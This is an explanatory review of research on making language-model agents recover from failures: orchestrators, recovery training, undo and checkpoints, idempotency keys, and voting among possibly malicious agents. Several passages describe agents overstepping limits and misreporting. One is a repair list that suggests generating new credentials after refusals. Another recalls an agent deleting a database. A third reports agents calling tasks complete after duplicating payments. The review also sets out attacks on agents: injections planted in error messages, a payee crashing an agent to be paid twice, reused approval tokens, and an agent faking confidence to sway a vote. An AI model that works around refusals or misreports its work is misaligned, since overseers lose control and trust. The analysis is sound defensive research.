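Babu and Agrawal also ran their orchestrator with a live language model, which chose the tools, wrote their arguments and composed the answers. The tools were still simulated. Self-healing, retrying and replanning each completed all 30 of their runs, so the test shows that the system works with a live model but not that it outperforms the alternatives. In another 60 runs, adding the verifier raised success from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run.

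The main simulation may also have favored the design, because the same two researchers wrote the faults and the table of repairs, and each injected fault corresponds to a row in the table. They acknowledge this risk. The tasks were short, averaging fewer than two tool calls, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

Diagnosis is much harder when the designer has not seen the errors before. Woo and colleagues finalized their rules for classifying error messages before looking at a benchmark called ToolMaze. On its explicit errors, the rules led to correct guidance in 29.8% of cases, wrong guidance in 3.9% and no guidance in 66.3%. Even so, the guidance raised success on these errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. Software given the exact type of every injected fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points. Part of that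 gap may come from the two systems presenting their guidance differently, but it suggests that tools should label their errors clearly so that the orchestrator doesn't have to infer the type from the wording.

Babu and Agrawal did not test the orchestrator against an attacker, who could target several parts of the loop. An attacker who controls a tool can choose which signals it produces, and could fake repeated timeouts to exhaust the budget or push the orchestrator towards a substitute tool that the attacker also controls. An error message can contain a prompt injection, which the orchestrator may copy into the model's instructions for the repair. The simulation also leaves out real side effects. Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter checks, and possibly human confirmation, before an orchestrator repeats an action such as a purchase.

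### PALADIN: training the model to recover

Another approach is to train the model itself to recover. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) started with recorded runs from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks. They introduced failures, cut each run off at the first one, and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovered or stopped with an explanation. This produced more than 50,000 training examples, including about a fifth that were runs without failures, so that the models would keep their ordinary skills.

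They then trained several open models to minimize

L = L(SFT) + λL(rec)

L(SFT) measures how badly the model predicts the example runs. L(rec) measures the same thing only for the text after a marker that introduces a recovery step, and λ sets how much extra weight this text receives. The model therefore learns the whole task, but training penalizes recovery errors more heavily.

PALADIN also keeps an external list of more than 55 failures with their repairs. When an error occurs, the system finds the most similar failure on the list and applies its repair. This makes PALADIN a hybrid of a trained model and a repair table like Babu and Agrawal's, and the results for Google's Gemma model give some idea of what each part contributes:

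| Version of Gemma | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| No recovery training or list | 23.8% |
| Trained on ToolBench's successful runs | 32.8% |
| A second model picks repairs from a prepared list | 76.3% |
| PALADIN's training without its list | 61.4% |
| PALADIN's training with its list | 89.7% |

Training only on successful runs did little to improve recovery. Giving an untrained model a prepared list of repairs helped more than PALADIN's training did without a list, and combining the two worked best. An operator who cannot retrain a model could therefore still get much of the benefit from an orchestrator.

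These figures depend heavily on GPT-5, which wrote the repairs, simulated the tools and graded the results. Its grading may have favoured recoveries that resembled its own. Vuddanti and colleagues also report that the models handled errors that were not on the list well, but the reported recovery rates for that test are identical to those for the ordinary test, which makes the claim hard to assess.

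For refused access, one entry in the list tells the agent to stop and report that it lacks permission, but another suggests generating new credentials if refusals persist. The second instruction would encourage roughly the behaviour that led to the PocketOS deletion. A designer of such a table would want a high recovery rate for timeouts, but not for refusals meant to stop the agent.

### SHIELDA: tracing a failure back to the plan

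A tool call may fail because the agent's plan was bad. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an orchestrator that can trace such a failure back to its cause. They compiled 36 types of exception, their term for a disruption to an agent's work, from 55 earlier studies. The types cover 12 parts of an agent system, including its goals, memory, plans, tools and other agents, a much wider range than Babu and Agrawal's eight failure classes.

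SHIELDA handles each exception with one of 48 patterns. Each pattern specifies an immediate response; whether to continue, skip the step or abort; and whether to leave the system's state alone, roll it back or compensate for outside effects. For a failed tool call, the usual pattern is to retry with increasing delays, continue if that works and leave the state unchanged. For poisoned memory, it is to reset the memory, abort and roll back. Babu and Agrawal's policy has no separate decision about state, although an agent that has already acted on bad data may need one.

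Zhou and colleagues tested SHIELDA on one case. They asked AutoPR, an agent that proposes code changes on GitHub, to add a made-up user as a reviewer and then note in the project's README that a review had been requested. The agent planned to do this by editing the file that controls its own automated workflow, but GitHub rejected the change because the agent lacked permission. Retrying would have failed every time, so SHIELDA traced the forbidden file back through the logs to the original plan. It then gave the agent a new prompt that forbade changes to workflow files, and the agent produced a plan that GitHub accepted.

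The researchers analysed the logs by hand and simulated the recovery, so this was a demonstration rather than a test of a working system. The recovered result is also questionable. The agent wrote the review request in a new text file and changed the README to say that a review had been requested. It did not add a reviewer, and the user it named did not exist. Zhou and colleagues count the run as a success, but a verifier that checked GitHub's list of reviewers would have rejected it.

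## Undoing an agent's actions: STRATUS and the repeated payment

A failed repair can leave a system worse off than the original fault did. STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs cloud services, undoes any repair that makes the system worse so it can safely try another. This works because STRATUS limits itself to changes it can reverse. When an agent acts on someone else's system, returning the agent to an earlier state can do new damage. In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that pays $500, crashes, goes back to a checkpoint from before the payment and pays again.

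### How STRATUS repairs a cloud service

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) aimed to repair cloud failures without human help. The services they worked with run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. An operator describes the system they want, such as three running copies of a web server, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the machines to match that description.

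STRATUS consists of four agents. A detection agent watches logs and alerts for signs of failure, and a diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. A mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out. If the repair makes the system worse, an undo agent reverses it. Ordinary software decides which agent runs next by following a state machine, which is a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. The language models choose what each repair contains but cannot skip a stage.

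The detection and diagnosis agents can only read the system. The mitigation agent can change it, but STRATUS checks its commands first and blocks some, including those that delete a whole group of programs or open an interactive session. Agents cannot operate interactive sessions and tend to get stuck in them. With GPT-4o, about one command in ten would have hung without these checks.

After each repair, STRATUS checks that the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy. In one test problem, a service was running the wrong program. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 requests failed, so the agent kept investigating. It found the mistake and replaced the program, and the next 120 requests all succeeded.

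### The no-regression rule

Chen and colleagues call their safety rule "transactional no-regression". To apply it, STRATUS needs a number for how bad the current state is:

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here s is the state of the system and μ(s) is its severity. A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. A complete outage has infinite severity.

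STRATUS runs each repair as a transaction, a series of commands whose changes are either kept or reversed as a whole. It records the starting state, runs the commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than at the start, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the starting state.

Because STRATUS compares the severity only at the start and end of a repair, it allows repairs that temporarily make things worse. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving programs off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS reverses the change, which brings the severity back to 15.

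The rule guarantees that, between transactions, the severity never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the failure. The design assumes that:

- only one agent at a time can change the system;
- undo restores the starting state exactly;
- no transaction has more than a fixed number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

The proof is by induction on transactions. Let b be the initial severity, and suppose the severity is at most b before some transaction. If STRATUS keeps the transaction's changes, the severity has not risen. If it reverses them, the system returns to its state before the transaction. Either way the severity is still at most b, and the same argument applies to the next transaction. Reading the system's state between transactions does not change that state. The proof does not use the limit on commands, which stops a failing repair from running for long.

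The guarantee has gaps that matter to users. It does not cover the time during a transaction, so in the example of the faulty version, users would have experienced a severity of 30 until the undo finished. The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent acts, whereas a real failure can spread by itself. The severity counts only alerts, broken commitments and unhealthy machines. If a repair deleted an archive that nobody was using that day, the severity might not change, and the rule would allow STRATUS to keep the repair.

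### How the undo works

Exact undo is the hardest of the assumptions to meet. Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected component's current description on a stack. To undo a transaction, it gives Kubernetes the saved descriptions from newest to oldest, and Kubernetes adjusts the machines to match each one. The undo agent follows this procedure without using a language model to choose what to reverse.

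STRATUS also refuses any action it has no way to undo, or replaces it with one it can undo. For example, when the mitigation agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. A rule like this would have stopped the agent at PocketOS from deleting the database, as long as the agent had no other way to reach Railway.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult where a program keeps its own data or deals with outside systems. If a faulty version of a shop's software runs for ten minutes, restoring the old version does not remove the wrong orders that the faulty one recorded or recall the emails it sent to customers.

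### What undo contributed

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of problems in which an agent has to repair a failure in a working but simulated cloud service. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| System (all with GPT-4o) | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
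| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it. Its first attempt solved only two, and a failed attempt usually left the system in a state that later attempts could not repair. Without undo, STRATUS did worse than the best other agent, which solved six. The sample is small, with each problem worth almost eight percentage points, but the difference is large. Repeated attempts also took longer and cost more. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, against 223 seconds and $0.21 for the best other agent.

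Removing undo did not change the success rate on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failed programs cleared the fault, because the benchmark's fault injector did not recognize a program after a restart. Restarts do little lasting damage, so there was little to undo. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting. ITBench also measures success mainly by whether alerts have stopped, so it would not reveal side effects that undo might have removed.

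### The repeated payment

Kubernetes keeps a description of everything STRATUS is allowed to change, so STRATUS always has something to restore. Bank customers, however, can't restore an earlier balance. Zheng and colleagues describe what can happen when an agent returns to an earlier state while the bank's records stay the same.

A user asks an agent to send $500 to a payee, Bob. The framework, the software that runs the agent, saves a checkpoint just before the payment. The agent then creates a unique reference number and submits the payment, which the bank carries out. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, but Bob controls that service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint, which has no record of the payment, so the agent creates a new reference number and pays again. The bank has never seen this number, so it treats the request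 as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

The bank and the checkpoint both worked as intended. A receipt service that crashed the agent by accident would have had the same effect. The duplicate is hard to spot afterwards because the bank's records contain two valid payments with different references. The agent is unlikely to report it either. In Li's tests of agents facing timeouts and other faults, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

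Engineers have long called a version of this difficulty the output commit problem. Once a program has sent something to the outside world, restoring the program cannot undo the sending. Before sending a request, conventional systems therefore save enough information to recreate the exact state that sent it. After a crash, they can send the same request again, and the receiver can recognize it as a repeat.

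### What an idempotency key needs

When a service first receives an idempotency key, it carries out the request and stores the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without carrying out the request again.

Li proves that, with such a service, an action happens exactly once if the client resends the request under the same key until the service acknowledges it. The shared key prevents the action from happening twice, and resending until acknowledgement ensures that it happens at least once. This holds even if the original request is delayed and arrives after the retry, the case in which checking the service's records fails.

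The proof depends on the client keeping the key. In the repeated payment, the agent created its key, a reference number, after the checkpoint, so the restore removed it. Zheng and colleagues blame the unpredictability of language models, which can write different text from the same input even on their most predictable setting because of rounding differences in the hardware. That contributes to the problem, but a conventional program that picked a random key after its checkpoint would also pick a new one after a restore. Saving the key somewhere the restore will not touch, before sending the request, protects against duplicates.

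Even without a restore, agents sometimes mishandle keys. In Li's tests with delayed requests, the duplicates came from the minority of retries that did not reuse the original key. In 56 of these retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% led to a duplicate. In two others, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both led to a duplicate.

A restored agent might reuse the key but describe the payment differently. Li's simulated billing service, like the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. The rejection prevents a second payment, but the agent must then interpret the error and might respond by creating a new key.

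The orchestrator can avoid these mistakes by managing the keys itself. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose deriving each key from an identifier for the task. The orchestrator would also log every model output and tool response. After a crash, the agent would reuse the logged results up to the point of failure, so the model would not have to write the same requests again. In Li's tests, when all the services accepted keys, software that automatically attached them raised the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once to 99%. In a more realistic version, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys.

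### A used approval that reappears

A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to delete a customer's data at the customer's request. A manager approves, which gives the agent a single-use token, and the agent deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent again holds the token and has no memory of using it, so the employee can tell it to delete a different customer's data.

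Whether this works depends on the server that receives the token. Zheng and colleagues' simulated server accepted the reused token in both attempts when it checked only that the token was genuine, but rejected every reuse when it kept a list of used tokens. An approval that named the customer would also have helped, because it would not have matched the second deletion.

The list of used tokens must also survive restores. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens. A single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's database from a snapshot. In that case the server, not the agent, had lost the record of the token's use.

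### The evidence that this happens

Zheng and colleagues ran a small experiment using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected repeated reference numbers. All ten restored runs repeated the payment, and none of the ten other runs did. This is good evidence that the restore caused the second payment. The experiment does not show how often a restored agent would change a reference number it still had, because the checkpoint came before the payment and probably never contained the number.

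They also looked for reports of similar problems in 12 agent frameworks and tools, and found at least 45, with at least one for each product. Users of CrewAI reported that it ran tasks twice and resent emails, and users of n8n reported repeated charges. A maintainer of LangGraph confirmed that it can run tools again when it resumes. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding cannot undo outside effects. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Some reports concern ordinary retries, or tools that ran again after a user gave permission, so they show a wider problem with repeated actions, but not how often a user would encounter it.

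In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) produced a double payment in a LangGraph workflow that paid invoices. The workflow sent the payment and checked the receipt in a single step, and LangGraph saved a checkpoint only after the whole step finished. A failure during the receipt check therefore made the workflow resume from before the payment and pay again. Making the payment its own step would leave much less time for this to happen, although a crash could still occur between the payment and the save.

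### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible action. After a restore, a separate language model would compare each new request with the record. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and focus on those that show what the agent intends, such as the recipient and the amount.

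If the new request matches an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without contacting the bank. Zheng and colleagues call this a replay. In the example, the agent would receive the confirmation of its first payment and carry on. If the request differs, for instance because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent what happened before. The agent can proceed only by declaring a fork, an explicit new branch of its history. This allows an operator to rewind an agent on purpose and try something else. But the fork does not reverse the first payment, so an agent that pays a second supplier in a new branch will have paid both.

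ACRFence warns the agent when it is about to reuse an approval. A warning might be enough for an agent that has lost its memory by accident. But it would be a weak defence against the dishonest employee, who gives the agent its instructions, so the server would still need its list of used tokens.

Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how accurate its comparison would be. They note that the model could misclassify requests and that an attacker could try to mislead it. A mistake in either direction could cause harm. If the model treated a new invoice as a repeat of an old one, the agent would receive the old receipt and report a payment that never happened, without raising an error.

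If the agent crashes after sending a request but before a response arrives, ACRFence has no response to replay, and the payment may or may not have gone through. Li's proof that checking alone cannot settle this question applies here too. A record of effects would therefore work best combined with keys that the orchestrator saves in advance.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

Checkpoints differ in how much they save. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and found three common levels:

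| What the checkpoint saves | Examples | What a restore leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's conversation and progress | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, other files, outside services |
| A whole virtual machine, including running programs | E2B | Anything stored outside the machine, outside services |

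Restoring only some of these can produce a combination that never existed. Suppose an agent fixes a security flaw in a program, tests the new version and notes that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the old files but keeps the note, the agent may rely on the note and release the flawed version. Wu and colleagues found problems of this general kind in all five systems they tested in detail.

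Saving the whole machine removes most of these mismatches, but not those with the outside world. An agent might save a list of current employees who should receive a confidential document. If one of them leaves the company before the restore, the restored list will still include that person, and the agent will send them the document. An agent should therefore recheck facts about the outside world after any restore before relying on them.

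A restore can also leave behind effects that nobody knows about. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent asks a cloud service for a new password and crashes before recording the password's identifier. After the restore, the agent asks again and receives a second password. The first still works, but the agent has no record of it and will never cancel it.

### Later designs for recoverable agents

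Rollback is still uncommon in agent systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. Several designs from 2026 offer one, mostly for files and simulated environments.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and its working folder together, so that the two always match. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong, which it keeps after the restore. In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy program without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. AgentRewind returned the agent to the moment before that command, keeping its earlier repairs, and the agent then chose the right setting. An agent without rewind tried to recreate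 the damaged files by hand, but its versions did not match the originals.

On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. A language-model agent adapted the tasks from five existing benchmarks, following rules set by Zhuang and colleagues. Many of the tasks involve commands that are hard to reverse, which favours a system that can rewind. On the full version of one of those benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. When the researchers restored the conversation but not the files, success on the 82 tasks fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% without rewinding. An agent whose memory does not match its files seems to do worse than one that does not rewind.

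AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services. It avoids repeating calls made before the checkpoint by restoring their results from a log. The effects of calls made after the checkpoint remain, and the agent may repeat those calls unless its note mentions them.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent should remember after a restore. The system keeps lessons about how the environment behaves and why the last attempt failed, but discards claims about the current situation, such as which objects the agent is carrying, because the restore may have made them false. In a simulated science laboratory, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 completed 76.8% of tasks with this method, compared with 70.5% when it kept the lessons without restoring the environment and 69.4% when it restored the environment without keeping the lessons.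 The system restored simulated worlds and, in one benchmark, the agent's own files. It does not treat payments, messages or other effects on outside services differently from other actions.

Another approach, proposed by Sun, Wang and Li in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), is to group an agent's steps into a transaction whose effects become visible only after validation. If validation fails, the system rolls back what it can and compensates for the rest. Their version for data analysis scored 74.6% on a benchmark of 104 tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model. On one group of these tasks, letting failed steps affect later ones lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. Their definition of a transaction includes outside actions, but the data analysis tasks don't test whether the system can compensate for a payment or a message.

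Holding back an outside effect requires the outside service to cooperate. Mraz and colleagues suggest that services treat an agent's changes as tentative until the agent confirms them, and cancel them automatically if no confirmation arrives. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is similar, except that the deletion goes ahead unless someone objects. Services could also state in advance whether and how each operation can be reversed, and accept a task identifier so that one request would reverse everything a task had done. Most services do not yet work in these proposed ways.

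Undo becomes harder when several agents work at once. If one agent edits a file and another builds on the edit, undoing the first agent's work breaks the second's. STRATUS avoids the problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which is slow. Mraz and colleagues propose recording what each agent reads and writes, so that the orchestrator could undo a failed task and only the work that relied on it. In one of their coding tests, running agents in parallel without such tracking cut the running time by about 40% but produced broken code. Scheduling the agents around their dependencies was still 1.23 times as fast as running them one after another.

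### Which actions can be undone

One theory of agent actions, which *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions, grades each action as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. The first of these grades answers a different question from the others. An idempotent action, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed", is safe to repeat, but it may or may not be possible to reverse. For recovery, the remaining grades matter most:

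| What is possible afterwards | Examples | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Edits to saved files, Kubernetes settings, a deletion that the service has delayed | A copy from before the change that the agent cannot damage |
| Compensation only | A completed payment, a public post, a rented server | A record of the action, and often another party's help |
| Neither | A leaked password or confidential email, a deletion with no surviving copy | A check before the action |

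An action's place in this table depends on the circumstances. A bank customer can usually undo a payment scheduled for tomorrow by cancelling it. Once the money has moved, the customer needs a refund, which may require the payee's agreement. An honest supplier who was paid $500 twice would probably return the second payment, but Bob, who crashed the agent to get it, would not. Payments to unfamiliar recipients therefore belong with the actions that need a check beforehand, even though a refund is possible in principle.

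For a payment, the check could be a spending limit, a list of approved recipients or a person's confirmation. The software that enforces the check has to keep its own count of what the agent has spent, where a restore can't reset it. Otherwise a $500 limit would have allowed both payments, because the restored agent would have appeared to have spent nothing.

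## Voting among agents when some are faulty or malicious

A designer can give several agents the same question and combine their answers, so that the good agents outvote the bad ones. The group can still fail if its honest members end up with different answers, or if they all accept the same wrong one. Computer scientists worked out how to prevent the first failure around 1980. Preventing the second is harder the more often agents make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

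### How many liars a group can withstand

A Byzantine agent is a group member that may behave in any way at all, including telling different members different things. The name comes from a story told by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. They reduced the problem to one commander who sends an order to everyone else. A solution must guarantee two things:

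- all loyal members follow the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

With f traitors, this is possible only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members, so one traitor requires a group of at least four, and two traitors require at least seven.

Three agents cannot guarantee agreement by comparing messages if one of them may lie. Suppose a coordinating agent tells agents A and B either to pay an invoice or to hold it, and A and B then tell each other what they heard. Agents must obey an honest coordinator, so if it tells both to pay, A must pay even if B lies and says the order was to hold. Now suppose the coordinator is the liar and tells A to pay and B to hold. B honestly reports "hold", so A receives the same messages as in the first case and must pay again. By the same reasoning, B must hold. The two honest agents act differently, and no rule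 that makes agents obey an honest coordinator can prevent this, because A cannot tell the two cases apart.

Adding a fourth member lets the group agree even if one member lies. The coordinator sends its order to A, B and C, each of them repeats it to the other two, and each follows the majority. If C lies, A and B each have two true copies and one false one. If the coordinator lies, A, B and C are all honest, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

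The bound assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that members know who sent each one and can detect a missing message, and that members do not sign their messages. With unforgeable signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method works for any number of traitors. In the group of three, B could show A the coordinator's signed order to hold, and both would know that the coordinator had lied.

In many agent systems, the operator's own orchestrator collects every answer and counts the votes, so no agent can send different answers to different agents. The bound matters more when agents with different owners exchange messages directly.

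Agents can agree on a wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting relies on all working processors producing the same output from the same input. Language models often give different answers to the same question even when they are working properly, so the reliability of their vote depends on how accurate they are and how correlated their errors are.

### A vote among seven agents

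Suppose seven agents decide whether an invoice is genuine, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least four of them are. If their errors are independent, the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven right answers add up to

0.115 + 0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210 = 0.967

so the group is right 96.7% of the time. If all seven make the same errors, they always vote together and the group is right 80% of the time, no better than one agent.

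Now suppose that some of the seven always vote for the wrong answer, while the others remain independent and 80% accurate:

| Agents that always vote wrong | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% |
| 1 | 90.1% |
| 2 | 73.7% |
| 3 | 41.0% |
| 4 | 0% |

Seven agents are enough to guarantee agreement when two are faulty or malicious. For the group to reach the correct answer, however, at least four of the five honest agents must be right, which happens 73.7% of the time. This makes the group less accurate than a single honest agent.

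Voting is more reliable when questions have many possible answers. If the most popular answer wins and honest mistakes never match the bad agents' answer, three right votes can beat two bad ones, and the group is right about 94% of the time. Bad agents that coordinate on one wrong answer therefore do more damage than the same number of agents making unrelated mistakes.

### Why copies of one model are not independent

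Copies of one model tend to share errors even if they never communicate, because they find the same questions hard. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is 80%. A vote among seven copies gets almost all the easy questions right and almost all the hard ones wrong, so accuracy rises only to 80.7%. More copies would not help. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

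Different models also share errors. Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a group is worth with the formula

n(eff) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one voter's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

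Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many items, so a clearer task might give better results. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes when choosing the better of two responses.

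A vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, on average 87% of the time. Voting also fails when no model has the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems.

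An operator might try to reduce shared errors by choosing models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are built on the same base model. It also found that accurate models share more errors, so shared errors may become more common as models improve.

The benefit of mixing developers seems to be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true. The chance that both accept a false claim is

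p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each accepts it. The first term is the overlap expected by coincidence, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In one of their tests, which read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly.

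The formula shows that improving accuracy can reduce shared mistakes more than adding variety does. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces them to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

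### The claim to tolerate six bad agents out of seven

Majority voting gives every agent equal weight. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting agents by confidence instead. The paper reports that its method, CP-WBFT, works when six of seven agents are malicious, while the classical bound allows only two.

CP-WBFT can measure confidence in two ways. In the simpler one, each agent reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. In the other, a small classifier trained on earlier right and wrong answers estimates whether the new answer is right from the model's internal activity while it answers.

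Each agent then compares its confidence with that of the agents it can communicate with, and adopts the answer of any that is more confident. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. For example, if six agents answer 40 with confidence 0.7 and one answers 35 with confidence 0.9, the group chooses 35. One good agent can therefore overrule six bad ones if its confidence is higher.

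With the classifier, and with every agent connected to every other, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. This does not contradict the theorem, because the experiment tested a different problem. In Lamport and colleagues' problem, traitors can lie in any way, and a loyal member has no independent way to know what the commander ordered. The questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had right answers, which a capable agent could work out without trusting anyone. Also, with six traitors among seven members, the one loyal member has no other loyal member to agree with. Lamport and colleagues call the problem "vacuous" in such cases.

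The "malicious" agents were weaker models that followed the rules. In the test with the classifier, they ran Llama 3 and the honest agent ran Llama 3.1. Zheng and colleagues chose questions on which the two models performed differently, and the starting accuracy of exactly one in seven suggests that the honest agent was always right and the others always wrong. The classifier then had to identify the one right answer.

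In the version with self-reported confidence, GPT-3.5-turbo played the malicious agents and GPT-4o-mini the honest one. On mathematics questions in the fully connected group, 70% of the initial answers were right, so the six malicious agents must have been right at least 65% of the time, even if the honest agent never made a mistake. This version did much worse on safety questions, where the agents had to recognize, for instance, that a question about killing someone in a video game is harmless. Accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 30.0% in the fully connected group, but fell from 17.1% to 4.3% when all messages had to pass through a malicious agent in the centre.

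Each test also used only ten questions, which were not a random sample. A perfect score would be unsurprising even if the method failed on one question in five. The results show that confidence can help a group find its most capable member, but they do not show that the group can withstand six attackers.

### One agent that lies about its confidence

If the agents' reported confidence decides the outcome, an attacker can sway the vote by claiming to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four strong honest agents, two weaker honest agents and one adversary. The adversary sent answers to other questions and always reported a confidence of 1.0.

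On 30 commonsense questions, with all agents connected to each other, CP-WBFT's average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, stayed at 69.5%. These averages include the adversary, which was always or almost always wrong. Among the six honest agents, final accuracy was about 17% with CP-WBFT and 81% with Self-Anchored Consensus.

The adversary defeated the version of CP-WBFT that relies on self-reported confidence. The classifier might have resisted this lie, but only if someone trustworthy had run the adversary's model and read its internal activity, which is rarely possible when the agent belongs to someone else.

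Self-Anchored Consensus ignores what agents say about their own confidence. It works in rounds:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with.
3. It scores each answer it receives by solving the problem itself and comparing the results.
4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer wants to tolerate.
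5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then keeps or revises its own.

Because the receiver does the scoring, an adversary gains nothing by reporting a confidence of 1.0. Lee and colleagues set F to 3, counting the adversary and the two weaker agents as potentially unreliable.

Discarding messages could split the network into parts that no longer influence each other. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require the network to be "(F + 1)-robust". For any two non-overlapping groups of agents in the network, at least one group must contain an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. If that agent discards answers from F of those neighbours, it still uses an answer from at least one. With F = 3, a fully connected network of seven agents just meets the condition.

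The condition keeps information moving but does not make it correct. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But if the scoring model is wrong, it can give false answers high scores and true answers low ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could discard good answers and remain wrong.

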